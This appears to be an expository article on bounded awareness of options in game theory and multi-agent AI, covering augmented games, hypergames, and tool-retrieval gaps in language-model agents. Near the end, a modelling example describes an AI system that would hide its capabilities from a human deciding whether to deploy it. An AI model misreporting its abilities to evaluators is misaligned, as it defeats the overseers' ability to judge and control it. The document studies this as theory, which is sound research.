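# Bounded awareness of action options in multi-agent AI systems

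## What does it mean for an agent to be unaware of an option?

An agent has bounded awareness when its picture of a situation leaves out some of the actions that it or another agent could take. Computer scientists and economists have built formal models of such gaps, in people and in machines, since the late 1980s (Schipper, 2014, *Awareness*). Bounded awareness matters for AI agents, programs that choose actions in pursuit of a task. It matters especially in multi-agent systems, where several agents bargain, divide up work or compete, and each one's result depends on what the others do. Many recent systems use language-model agents, which are large language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. All of these agents choose among the options they are aware of, so an agent that is unaware of the best option will not find it by reasoning carefully about the others.

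In game theory, a game consists of players, an action set for each point at which a player has to move, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each ending is for each player. An action set contains everything the player can do at that point; "option", "action" and "move" are interchangeable here. A strategy is a full plan, with an action for every situation in which the player might have to move. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* gives a minimal example. Ann picks up or down while Bob picks left or right, and each receives 1 if they land on up-left or down-right, and 0 otherwise. Both of these pairs are equilibria, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

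Game theorists usually assume that all the players know the game, know that the others know it, and so on. That assumption often fails in real situations. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, mention customers who do not realise they can lodge a complaint, and armies facing a technology they have never heard of.

### A game with one move missing

Halpern and Rêgo open their paper with a small game. Player A moves first and can either stop, which ends the game, or pass the move to player B. If A passes, B chooses between two moves, "across" and "down".

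| Course of play | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 1 | 1 |
| A passes, B plays across | 0 | 2 |
| A passes, B plays down | 2 | 3 |

Suppose first that both players are aware of every option. If B gets to move, it plays down because it prefers 3 to 2. A can work this out in advance, and passes because it prefers 2 to 1. These strategies form an equilibrium and give both players the most they can get.

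If A is unaware that B can play "down" and everything else stays the same, A perceives a game in which B's only reply is "across", which leaves A with 0. So A stops, and each player gets 1. B knows about the better move but never gets the chance to make it. A makes no mistake in reasoning. A would pass if it learned that B was going to play "down", but A, in the paper's words, "cannot even contemplate this possibility, let alone know it".

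The full game has a second equilibrium, in which A stops even though both players are aware of every move, so A's stopping does not prove that A is unaware of anything. In this equilibrium B plans to play across, which means A would lose by passing, and B loses nothing by the plan because B never moves. A follow-up paper, *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Rêgo and Halpern, 2007), explains that such an equilibrium looks unreasonable because it rests on a threat B would not want to carry out, since across gives B a lower payoff than down. One defence of such threats is to imagine that B leaves a computer program to play the game and walks away. Rêgo and Halpern point out that this defence fails once awareness can change, because a player who discovers a new move has to write a new program.

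### Why zero probability is not the same thing

An uncertain agent knows of the option and attaches a probability to it. If A has heard of "down" but doubts that B will play it, A can weigh a gain of 2 against a gain of 0, and should pass if B is more likely than not to play "down". Evidence about B can change that probability. If A is unaware of "down", it has no such probability to update. Schipper's chapter describes unawareness as "the lack of conception rather than the lack of information", and treats an agent as either having a possibility in mind or not, with no degrees in between.

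There are several reasons not to equate being unaware of an option with giving it a probability of zero. Schipper (2012), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, quotes a referee who had called this equation folk wisdom among readers of this literature. The two do predict the same move in the game above, where A stops if A is unaware that B can play down, and also if A is certain that B will not.

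The simplest difference between unawareness and zero probability is that an agent must have an event in mind to give it any probability, even zero, as Li (2008) observes in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*. This matters in the two-move game. If A gives "down" zero probability but is aware of the move and its payoffs, A can see that B prefers 3 to 2, and a moment's thought should then lead A to raise that probability. An A that is unaware of "down" can't reason this way.

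Probabilities also have to add up. If an event has probability zero, its negation has probability one, whereas an agent who has never conceived of an event has never conceived of its failing to happen either. Schipper turns this into a test with three contracts for the sale of a firm that may face a lawsuit:

- Under the first contract, the buyer bears the cost of the lawsuit.
- Under the second, the seller bears it.
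- Under the third, the seller bears it, and the buyer pays the seller extra if no lawsuit comes.

A buyer who is indifferent between the first two might think the lawsuit impossible, and one who is indifferent between the second and the third might think it certain. A buyer who has missed the relevant clauses in a long document is indifferent among all three, and no assignment of probabilities produces that pattern. Li doubts that such tests are of much use, because asking people to rank bets on an event makes them aware of it. Schipper's example of a long legal document partly answers this objection, because a buyer can be shown the clause without noticing it.

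Unaware agents also learn differently. *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) describes players in a standard game as learning by exclusion: they start with every possible course of play and eliminate those that the evidence rules out. This process cannot add a possibility that was missing at the start. When a player does become aware of a new possibility, they may need to rebuild their old beliefs. Li imagines an urn of red, black and white balls and a colour-blind bettor who is unaware of the red balls because he takes them for black. If a third of the balls are of each colour, he will at first think black twice as likely as white. When he hears about the red balls, he will think black and white equally likely. If he had known about red from the start but given it zero probability, ordinary updating would have left the ratio of black to white unchanged.

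Li's best example of being unaware of an option is Charlie, who is deciding whether to walk in the park. He has not thought of rain, so the option "walk with an umbrella" does not occur to him. If he had thought of rain but given it zero probability, he would have considered that option and rejected it as a nuisance. He could also have planned to take an umbrella only if it rains, which he cannot do while unaware of rain.

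Li concedes that a modeller can always reproduce an unaware agent's behaviour with zero probabilities. The modeller sets up two separate lists of possibilities, one for before the discovery and one for after, and gives the second list zero probability at the start. But such a model can be made to fit any behaviour, so it rules nothing out. Nor can an agent protect itself, at least in the ordinary way, by setting aside a little probability for whatever it has missed. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) notes that an agent that knew which possibilities it was failing to consider could shift some probability onto them. An agent with awareness of unawareness can't do this, because it suspects that it is missing something but doesn't know what.

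### Three places where an option can be missing

In Halpern and Rêgo's example, A was unaware of one of B's moves. Two other gaps in awareness are possible in the same game.

An agent can be unaware of one of its own options. Suppose B is the one who has never thought of "down". If A passes, expecting a payoff of 2, B plays across and gets 2 instead of the available 3, while A gets 0. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) defines a strategy so that a player can choose only actions she is aware of.

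An agent can also know every move in the game and still be wrong or unsure about which moves the other agent is aware of. Halpern and Rêgo analyze a version in which A and B are both aware of "down", but A thinks that B is unaware of it with probability *p*. An unaware B would play across and an aware B would play down, so passing is worth 2(1 − *p*) to A and stopping is worth 1. A passes if *p* is below one half. If *p* is above one half, A stops and both players get 1, even though both know every move. A's uncertainty is an ordinary probability about B's awareness.

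Mistakes at this level can cost more than a missing move would. *Games with Unawareness* (2020) has an example in which Alice and Bob choose at the same time, with these payoffs (Alice's first):

| | Bob plays b1 | Bob plays b2 | Bob plays b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays a1 | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Alice plays a2 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Alice plays a3 | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

The only equilibrium of this game is a2 with b1, which gives each player 2. Both players know the whole table, but Alice believes Bob is unaware of a3. She therefore thinks he considers only the top two rows, where a1 with b2 is an equilibrium that gives each player 3, and expects him to play b2. She plays her best reply, a3, expecting a payoff of 4. Bob knows what she believes about him, so he foresees her choice and plays b3. Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 1.

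The outcome depends on the assumption that Alice expects Bob to settle on the better of the two equilibria in the smaller table. If she had expected b1, she would have played a2, and her error would have done no harm. Still, both players in this example are aware of all their own options and all of each other's, so the harm comes entirely from Alice's mistaken belief about how Bob sees the game.

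### How an AI agent's menu comes to be partial

The designer of a robot or a character in a simulated world usually gives it a definite set of actions. A language-model agent acts through text, queries and tool calls, and *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) notes that this enlarges the action space and leaves the agent to reason about its structure. Although the model can output any string of words, it can still be unaware of actions that would have an effect, for at least five reasons.

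- The designer fixes the action space. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes agents that work through predefined commands such as Search and Click, and methods that block any output outside a set grammar.
- The prompt or the tool list omits something. When a catalogue of tools is long, a separate program called a retriever often decides which ones the agent sees.
- A language model proposes the candidates. In the set-up of *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the model writes out some reasoning and then samples an action that depends on it, so an idea absent from the reasoning may never become a candidate.
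- The program prunes options to save computation, as game-playing programs do when there are too many moves to search.
- The agent falsely believes that an option is unavailable, for example that a working tool on its list is broken.

Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, measured how often retrieved tool lists are incomplete and how this affects an agent's success. The study used AppWorld, a test environment of everyday apps, where a typical request needs about six of 456 available functions. The best retriever included every required function in its top 16 picks for only about a third of the requests. Zhang then ran an agent on 60 tasks, giving it only the 16 picks for each task. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks where the picks included every required function and on 2 of the 39 where they did not.

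That contrast overstates the harm a little, because the tasks with incomplete menus may also have been harder. Zhang checked by giving the agent exactly the functions it needed on those 39 tasks. It then succeeded on 26 and still failed on 13, so the missing functions explain most of the failures. The experiment measures how much missing functions reduce the agent's success, but it does not establish whether the agent noticed they were missing. An agent that needs a password and finds no way to log in might well suspect that something is missing.

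Of the functions that the best retriever failed to deliver, 58% ranked between 17th and 50th, just below the cutoff. Schipper's chapter gives a similar human example, a person who stops at the first satisfactory search result and stays unaware of better ones further down. The full catalogue, at about 65,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), would have fitted into the model's input, but leaving most of it out saves money at every step.

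Pruning and false belief differ from unawareness in the strict sense. A program that prunes a move had the move, or a rule for generating it, and discarded it. An agent that falsely believes a tool is broken knows the tool exists but is wrong about its condition. Researchers study these cases alongside unawareness because in all three the agent leaves the option out of its comparison when it chooses. An observer who sees only the agent's choices often cannot tell which of the three was the cause.

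Halpern and Rêgo suggest that their model of unawareness can also apply to games such as chess, where players know the rules but cannot follow every line of play to its end, if "lack of awareness" is read as "unable to compute". They also extend the model to players with false beliefs about the game, such as one who wrongly thinks that an opponent cannot make a certain move.

The causes differ most in how they can be undone. An agent can correct a false belief about a tool with one test call, and it can recover a pruned move with more computing time. But an agent that has never conceived of an option does not know what to test or where to use the extra time.

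## How can a game be described when the players see different moves?

In the late 1960s the economist John Harsanyi developed a way to analyse games whose players know different things. Suppose a buyer does not know whether a seller's costs are high or low. Harsanyi's method adds a chance move at the start of the game, in which "nature" picks the seller's type, a label for what the seller privately knows. Only the seller sees the pick. Both players know the enlarged game, including the odds of each type, so the usual equilibrium analysis applies.

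Halpern and Rêgo observe that this method, like its later variants, works only if every player is aware of every possible move. In their two-move example, A stops or passes, and after a pass B plays "across" or "down". If A is unsure whether B can play "down", the method can add a move in which nature picks between a B who can and a B who can't. This doesn't work if A has never conceived of "down", because A could not understand a game with "down" in one of its branches.

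### Why crossing out the missing move is not enough

The obvious repair is to delete the unknown move and analyse what remains. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2012), in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*, show where this goes wrong with an example about concerts. Call the players Ann and Bob. Each chooses a concert without seeing the other's choice, with these payoffs (Ann's first):

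| | Bob: Bach | Bob: Stravinsky | Bob: Mozart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: Bach | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Ann: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ann: Mozart | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

Mozart is Bob's best choice whatever Ann does. Suppose the Mozart concert is in a distant town and Bob can get there only if Ann lends him her car. If she lends it, Bob goes to Mozart, so she does best to go too and gets 2. If she keeps it, Bob can work out that she must be hoping for more than 2, and only Bach offers her that. So he goes to Bach as well, and Ann gets 3. Bob infers what Ann intends from an option she turned down, which game theorists call forward induction.

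Now suppose that the Mozart concert is in town and Bob has never heard of it, though Ann could tell him. If she keeps quiet, Bob learns nothing from her silence because he doesn't know there was anything to tell. He has to choose between Bach and Stravinsky and can't tell which one she will pick. In both stories Bob can't go to Mozart unless Ann acts, but she can count on meeting him at Bach only when the obstacle is the car. However, *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness* (2023) notes that neither an unknown action nor an unavailable one necessarily gives the sharper prediction.

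Keeping the possibility in the game but giving it zero probability does not work either. Heifetz and colleagues imagine a decision maker choosing between two policies with advice from an expert who shares her interests and would be heavily penalized for lying. She is aware only of circumstances in which the first policy is better, so if the expert recommends the second, she can only suppose that the expert has behaved irrationally, and she sticks to the first. If she had been aware of circumstances in which the second is better but had given them zero probability, she would see that only they explain the recommendation, and she would follow it. An unaware decision maker might also invent an explanation, such as that the expert is working against her, and reject good advice for that reason.

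### Halpern and Rêgo's collection of games

Halpern and Rêgo describe the game separately for each point of view. They start from an ordinary game tree, called the underlying game. Each node is a point where a player moves, each branch is a move, and each ending has a payoff for every player. Nodes that a player cannot tell apart when it is her turn form an information set.

An augmented game adds a record to every node of such a tree, listing the courses of play that the player who moves there is aware of. A player's awareness can grow during the game but never shrink. For instance, when one investor uses an unusual strategy, others may learn that it exists. A modeller can also add extra chance moves that determine who is aware of what, and can use these to represent one player's doubts about another's awareness.

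Because the players may disagree about what the game is, a full description needs a collection of augmented games. One is the modeller's game, which describes what can really happen. Each of the others describes the game as a player perceives it, or as one player thinks another perceives it. For each node in each game, a function gives the game that the moving player believes to be the true one and the information set she believes she is in. This function must satisfy several consistency rules. For example, if a player is unaware of a move, nobody in the game she perceives can be aware of it.

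In one version of the two-move game, both players know every move, but A thinks that B is unaware of "down" with probability *p*. Describing this version requires three games.

| Game | What it contains | Who believes it is the true game |
|---|---|---|
| Modeller's game | The two-move game with all its moves | B |
| A's game | A chance move that makes B unaware of "down" with probability *p*, then the two-move game | A |
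| Small game | The two-move game without "down" | The unaware B that A imagines, and A as that B imagines A |

A player cannot plan for situations that involve moves she has never thought of. Halpern and Rêgo therefore give each player a separate local strategy for each game she might believe to be the true one. The example needs four local strategies: one for A in A's game, one for B in the modeller's game, and one for each player in the small game.

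A generalized Nash equilibrium is a set of local strategies, each a best reply to the others in its own perceived game. When *p* is below one half, passing is worthwhile for A, and the example has an equilibrium in which A passes in A's game and B plays "down" in the modeller's game. In the small game, A stops and B would play "across". When *p* is above one half, A stops in A's game too. The equilibrium that rests on B's empty threat to play "across" exists for every value of *p*.

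The definition treats a player before and after a discovery as two different agents. Halpern and Rêgo defend this by arguing that a player who discovers a move can no longer change what she did earlier, and that she had no reason to prepare before the discovery. They also put no limits on how her strategies in different games relate, since one new move may change her whole plan. Li's model of sequential games, as they describe it, is stricter because it requires a player who is aware of the same moves of her own at the same point to act the same way there, whichever game she believes she is playing. Taken literally, that rule would exclude the equilibrium in which A passes in A's game and stops in the small game, although A has a good reason to do both.

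Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game with awareness has at least one generalized Nash equilibrium. Their proof translates the whole collection into one large standard game:

- Nature first picks one game from the collection, giving each a positive probability.
- Play follows that game, without the moves that the players are unaware of.
- Each pair of a player and a perceived game counts as a separate player.
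- Such a player earns the usual payoff if nature picked the game it believes in, and 0 otherwise.

In the example, nature picks one of three games, and there are four players. The probabilities nature uses make no difference, because each player cares about the result in only one game. The Nash equilibria of the large game match the generalized equilibria of the original one to one, and a known theorem guarantees that the large game has an equilibrium. The proof covers infinite collections too, because each player's payoff depends on finitely many others.

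With its opening chance move, the large game resembles Harsanyi's method, but only the modeller can write it down, because a player cannot describe a move they are unaware of. Halpern and Rêgo report that the one-to-one correspondence fails for sequential equilibrium, a stricter solution that excludes empty threats. They still expect that a more refined construction will prove that such equilibria exist.

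### Virtual moves and players who cannot see the end

Halpern and Rêgo represent awareness of unawareness with a virtual move, a placeholder in a player's perceived game for the unknown move. The player cannot describe what would follow it, so she uses her best guess about the payoffs.

Suppose A knows only of "across" but suspects that B has another reply. A adds a virtual move to B's options. If A guesses that B would prefer this move to "across" and that it would leave A with more than 1, A passes. If A guesses that it would leave A with less than 1, A stops, as before. The guess can be badly wrong, and B may have no other move.

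A virtual move can change behaviour even if the player who imagines it never learns what it stands for. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that an army may make peace overtures because it believes the enemy has some technology that the army cannot imagine. Players can also include virtual moves of their own, and may delay a decision in the hope of discovering more options. Every game of this kind still has a generalized Nash equilibrium.

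Halpern and Rêgo compare their method to chess programs, which search the tree of moves to a certain depth and then score each position they reach as though the game ended there. The payoffs that follow a virtual move serve the same purpose as those scores. Halpern and Rêgo consider this a much more reasonable description of chess than the complete tree, which no player can compute.

*Short Sight in Extensive Games* (Grossi and Turrini, 2012) studies players who may not see any ending of the game. Each player sees only part of the tree ahead and ranks the positions in view by a fixed list of criteria. In chess, the list might be checkmate first, then a draw, then having more material. The player reasons backwards from the furthest positions she can see. Grossi and Turrini prove that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium, and that their games are a special case of Halpern and Rêgo's.

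Their example shows how much depends on how a player scores positions. Black looks two moves ahead, counts material, and pushes a pawn that will soon become a queen. White brings up the king, Black's only legal move is to make the queen, and White then checkmates with a pawn. Black loses with a queen against two pawns, even though Black is aware of the rules and every piece on the board.

### A forest of game trees

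Heifetz and colleagues build a similar model from fewer parts. They begin with one tree of all physical moves and cut branches from it to make smaller trees. Together these trees form a forest, in which one tree ranks as more expressive than another if it contains all of the other's nodes and more. An information set for a node in one tree may lie in a less expressive tree.

The concert example needs two game trees. The larger tree includes the Mozart concert and Ann's choice whether to mention it, while the smaller one has only the choice between Bach and Stravinsky. If Ann says nothing, the players are at a node in the larger tree, but Bob's information set lies in the smaller one. His information set therefore represents both what he cannot tell apart and what he cannot conceive of. Halpern and Rêgo also put information sets in the underlying game, and Heifetz and colleagues argue that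 this is why they need so many extra conditions to keep the perceived games consistent.

The two models also differ in how they predict play. Heifetz and colleagues doubt that unaware players could reach an equilibrium. An equilibrium makes sense as the result of learning or agreement, and players who have just discovered that they are in a different game have had neither. They therefore use a version of rationalizability, which requires only that each player's strategy be a best reply to some reasonable belief about the others. A surprised player in their model tries to explain the others' past moves as deliberate, so a player who hears of a new option from a rival should ask why the rival mentioned it. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) uses the same forests to study self-confirming equilibrium, which players can reach by discovering the game and learning how others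 behave.

*Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* tests how much of the standard theory still holds in these forests. A player can randomise by drawing a complete plan before the game starts (a mixed strategy) or by drawing an action each time she has to move (a behaviour strategy). Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two are interchangeable exactly when players have perfect recall, meaning that they remember what they knew and did. Most applied game theory relies on that result. But a player who is unaware of some actions can draw only a partial plan in advance.

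The paper extends perfect recall to also require that players never lose awareness of an action. Each mixed strategy then still has an equivalent behaviour strategy, provided that players have no "delusions". A deluded player reaches a point that her picture of the game cannot explain, and makes up a false past to account for it. The other half of Kuhn's theorem, that perfect recall follows if the two kinds of strategy are interchangeable, holds only when awareness stays constant along every path of play within each tree. The paper shows by example that this condition cannot be weakened. The condition excludes players who learn of new moves during play, although the forests can describe them.

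### Views of views, and awareness that nothing contradicts

Feinberg's *Games with Unawareness* lists the perceived games: how Alice views the game, how she thinks Bob views it, how she thinks he thinks she views it, and so on. These views can change with the history of play. In one example, two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma ten times. Each round gives both players 2 if they both cooperate, 3 to a player who defects alone, and 0 to both if they both defect. Both players know about defection, but each believes the other is unaware of it and would learn of it from any defection. Each therefore plans to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, expecting a total of 21. They both do so and end with 18. Feinberg shows that a modeller can convert a one-shot game with unawareness into Harsanyi's kind of game, but the equilibria of the converted game include behaviour that Feinberg's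 own solution rules out.

All these models take the players' awareness as given. Čopič and Galeotti, in *Awareness as an Equilibrium Notion*, make it part of the equilibrium, by requiring that what happens must not contradict anyone's picture of the game. They use this table:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 6, 4 | 8, 7 |
| Row plays 2 | 5, 9 | 10, 10 |

Suppose Row and Column are each unaware of their own action 2, and each believes that both of them have only action 1 in mind. They play 1 and 1 for payoffs of 6 and 4, see what they expected, and never learn that they could have received 10 each. Now suppose each player is unaware of the *other's* action 2. Column plays 2 whatever Row does, which Row thought impossible, so no awareness equilibrium exists. As Čopič and Galeotti let players be aware of more actions, the awareness equilibria converge to the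 ordinary Nash equilibria.

### Hypergames

Bennett introduced hypergames in 1977 to analyse conflicts after they had happened. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines a hypergame as a set of perceived games, one for each player. A perceived game lists the players, the actions and everyone's preferences as that player sees them, and any of these may be wrong. The preferences can be simple rankings, so the modeller doesn't have to invent numbers for real conflicts.

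Later work sorted hypergames into levels:

- At level 0, everyone perceives the same game.
- At level 1, the perceived games differ, but nobody suspects it.
- At level 2, at least one player realises that others may see a different game, and has beliefs about what they see.
- At level 3, players also have beliefs about what others believe about perceived games.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much the level can matter. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Alice knows all three moves, but Bob has never heard of scissors and assumes Alice has not either. In the game he perceives, paper beats rock and ties with itself, so he always plays paper. At level 1, Alice does not know that Bob is unaware of scissors, so she plays the equilibrium of the full game, picking each move a third of the time. Against paper she wins, ties and loses equally often, so her average payoff is 0. At level 2, she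 knows Bob is unaware of scissors, so she always plays it and wins every round.

The same game again shows why an unknown move differs from an unavailable one. Suppose Bob knows about scissors but only Alice is allowed to play it. In equilibrium, Bob plays rock a third of the time and paper otherwise, while Alice plays paper two thirds of the time and scissors otherwise. Alice wins 1/3 per round on average. When Bob is unaware of scissors and Alice knows it, she wins three times as much. Bob would learn of scissors the first time he lost to it, but a one-shot hypergame doesn't specify what he would do next.

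The usual solution, hypergame Nash equilibrium, requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every perceived game. No pair of strategies does this here. The only equilibrium of the full game uses scissors, which is not in Bob's game. The only equilibrium of Bob's game is for both players to play paper, which Alice would not do.

A second kind of hypergame, the hypergame normal form, describes a single player's uncertainty about how the opponent is reasoning. In the survey's example, the player gives a weight of one half to an opponent who has no scissors and mixes rock and paper evenly, and one quarter each to an opponent who plays as people do online and one who mixes all three moves evenly. Paper is the best reply to the weighted average of these opponents, with an expected payoff of about 0.25 per round. To account for the danger of being outguessed, the player then picks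 a number *g* between 0 and 1 and scores each strategy as (1 − *g*) times its expected payoff plus *g* times its worst case. Always playing paper has a worst case of −1, so it scores higher than mixing all three moves evenly, which scores 0, only if *g* is below about 0.2.

Trencsenyi and colleagues also surveyed how researchers use hypergames. Their search, since updated to April 2026, found 380 publications. They kept 49 in which the hypergame affects what an agent does or how it reasons. The excluded publications include 202 that did not really use the theory and 74 that used it only for an outside analyst. They judge that 35 of the 49 use a complete hypergame model, but nearly half are theoretical and include no running system. Of the 15 practical applications, 9 use simplified hypergame models. Cybersecurity is the largest field, because defenders often want attackers to misperceive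 the game. Only three of the 49 specify how their agents are built.

The survey's main criticism is that agents lack a general language for describing and reasoning about hypergames. Earlier software could analyse hypergames, but a person had to write out each perceived game.

As a partial remedy, *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) offers a small logical language and a program that works backwards from an outcome. The user enters the real game and the moves the players made. For each player, the program generates every perceived game that contains that player's own move, then keeps the combinations of games in which the players' moves were rational. The strong standard of rationality is hypergame Nash equilibrium. The weak standard requires only that each player's move belong to some equilibrium of that player's own perceived game, so it still works when one player's perceived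 game omits the other's move.

The main test is the fall of France in 1940. The French command considered two possible German attacks, on the fortified Maginot Line or in the north, and sent its reinforcements north. Germany attacked through the Ardennes, which the French had thought impassable. Reinforcing the north was rational in the game the French perceived. The German attack is harder to explain, because in the full game, with three options on each side, the equilibrium is for Germany to attack in the north. The program found only one perceived game in which the Ardennes attack is rational, and in that game Germany is sure that France will reinforce the north. Bennett and a co-author had reached the same conclusion by hand in 1979, when they assumed that Germany had intelligence about the French plan.

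Such a clear answer is unusual, and it depends on assumptions that Trencsenyi built in, above all that any gain for one side was an equal loss for the other. When the program searched for explanations of why two players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, it found 16 combinations of perceived games, which differ in how far each player cares about the other and expects the same in return. Čopič and Galeotti identify the underlying problem, which is that an observer who knows nothing about the players' awareness can justify any pair of moves by supposing that the players were aware of no other moves. A search of this kind can therefore list the explanations that fit but cannot show which is true. The current language also handles only two players who each move once.

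### What each model can express, and what it costs

A modeller can often describe the same situation in several of these models, but they differ in what they make easy and in how quickly they grow.

| Model | What it can express | What it costs to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented games | Awareness that grows during play, suspected moves, false beliefs about payoffs or about who moves | The equivalent standard game can be very large, and the collection of games can be infinite |
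| Forests of trees | Growing awareness and doubts about others' awareness; suspected moves in the most general version | One tree for each level of awareness that matters, up to 2^*k* if any of *k* moves may be missing |
| Feinberg's views | Every level of views about views, also as play unfolds | Potentially endless lists of views |
| Awareness equilibrium | Stable situations in which nothing reveals the missing actions | Little for small tables, but no account of how players get there |
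| Hypergames | Different players, actions and preferences, from rankings alone | One game per player at level 1; with *n* players, *n*² at level 2 and *n*³ at level 3 |

For five agents, a level-3 hypergame contains 125 perceived games. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) simplifies the description with diagrams that show which decisions and chance events influence which others, and with perceived games that can refer to one another. In its example, an AI system chooses whether to report its capabilities truthfully, and a human then decides whether to deploy it. The human is testing for honesty and already knows the system's capabilities. The system believes that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and knows only what the system reports. Two perceived games are enough to represent the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs,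 because the system believes that its mistaken version of the game is common knowledge.

The example also casts doubt on using equilibrium to predict play. A highly capable system would hide its abilities, and the human would notice the lie and refuse to deploy it. This outcome follows naturally from what each of them believes, yet it is not a Nash equilibrium in either perceived game. Foxabbott and colleagues therefore cut off the chain of beliefs at a finite depth, work out the best reply at the lowest level, and then move up one level at a time.

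Nobody has a general rule for how many levels to include. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at level 3, partly because people seldom reason further than that, though programs might. Halpern and Rêgo point to the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals must attack together or not at all, and no finite number of levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge is enough for them to do it. They also cite work that found conditions under which each further level of belief matters exponentially less than the one before. They suspect that deep levels of awareness are likewise decisive in some games and negligible in others.

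## Who gains and who loses when an option is missing?

Learning of another option cannot hurt someone who decides alone, provided she judges it correctly, because she can ignore it. In a game, it can leave her worse off because the other players respond to what they think she will do. Being unaware of an option can therefore help a player, hurt her, or hurt everyone.

### Two games in which ignorance can pay

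Suppose Ann and Bob play one round of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so a player who is aware of both options defects. A player who has never thought of defecting cooperates.

| Who is aware of defection | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
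|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| Only Ann | 3 | −1 |
| Only Bob | −1 | 3 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 |

Both players do better when neither has thought of defecting than when both have. But Ann's own unawareness always lowers her payoff by 1, from 3 to 2 if Bob is unaware and from 0 to −1 if he is aware. She comes out ahead only because Bob's unawareness raises her payoff by 3. This makes the good result fragile, because a player who discovers defection gains 1 by using it, while the other drops from 2 to −1. The result also depends on each player being unaware of their *own* option. If each knows that they can defect but thinks the other cannot, both defect in the hope of getting 3, and both get 0.

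In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each either dares (drives on) or swerves. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 0. If both dare, they crash and each gets −10. If both swerve, suppose that each gets −0.5.

| | Bob dares | Bob swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Ann dares | −10, −10 | 0, −1 |
| Ann swerves | −1, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Suppose Ann does not know that she can swerve, so she drives on. If Bob knows that she is unaware of this option, he compares −10 for driving on with −1 for swerving, and swerves, so Ann wins. If Bob does not know, he may drive on because he expects her to swerve, and then both get −10.

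This risk matters more when Bob is more likely to dare. If he dares with probability *q*, daring is worth −10*q* to Ann, and swerving would be worth −0.5 − 0.5*q*. Not knowing about swerving therefore lowers her expected payoff whenever *q* is above 1/19, or about 5%. If neither driver knows about swerving, they are certain to crash, which is the worst joint result in Chicken, whereas players in the prisoner's dilemma get the best joint result when neither knows about defecting.

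In both games, an unaware player gains only because of what the other player does. If Bob's behaviour stayed the same and Ann predicted it correctly, an extra option could never make her worse off. So being unaware of an option can help Ann only if it changes what Bob does. In Chicken, Bob must know that she is unaware, or at least act as though he does. In the prisoner's dilemma, her unawareness can't change what Bob does if he is aware of defection, because he defects whatever he expects from her.

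Predicting the other player correctly matters too. In Feinberg's example, Alice did badly with an option because she wrongly thought Bob had never heard of it. A player can also lose by not knowing the *other* player's options, as in the earlier games with "down" and with scissors.

Ann cannot exploit her unawareness of swerving in Chicken, because she would have to know about swerving to do so. A driver who does know about it could try to get the same result by feigning ignorance or by visibly locking the steering wheel in advance.

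### What an expert reveals to the person who sets the limits

A player who knows of more options than the others has to decide which ones to mention. Keeping quiet about an option often fails when the others have thought of it but are unsure whether it exists. Halpern and Piermont (2018), in *Partial Awareness*, describe a buyer who wonders whether a computer has a certain feature and knows that the seller could prove it. If the seller offers no proof, the buyer concludes that the feature is missing. A buyer who has never thought of the feature concludes nothing from the seller's silence, just as Bob concluded nothing when Ann kept quiet about the Mozart concert.

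Auster and Pavoni (2023), in *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness*, work out what an expert would hold back from a principal, the person or organisation for whom the expert acts. The expert might be a purchasing manager who knows of more products than the head office does. No money changes hands beyond any fixed salary, and events take place in this order:

1. The expert tells the principal about as many further actions as he likes.
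2. The principal lists the actions that she permits. She can list only actions she is aware of.
3. The expert learns the circumstances, which the principal never sees, and picks an action from the list.

Actions are numbers, and the expert always prefers a higher one than the principal does. In Auster and Pavoni's main example, a number θ between 0 and 1 represents the circumstances, with every value equally likely. The expert's ideal action is θ and the principal's is θ − β, where β measures how far they disagree. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen action and their own ideal.

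When β = 0.1, a principal who is aware of every action does best to permit all actions up to a cap of 1 − 2β, or 0.8. The cap binds when θ is between 0.8 and 1. Over that range, her ideal action lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and averages 0.8.

If the principal is unaware of the actions around 0.8, the expert does best to reveal everything except the actions between about 0.72 and 0.88. The principal then permits everything up to 0.72, and also 0.88. She permits 0.88 because her average ideal is still 0.8 when the expert wants more than 0.8, 0.72 and 0.88 are equally far from that ideal, and the model settles ties in the expert's favour. If she had known about 0.8, she would have made it the cap and refused 0.88.

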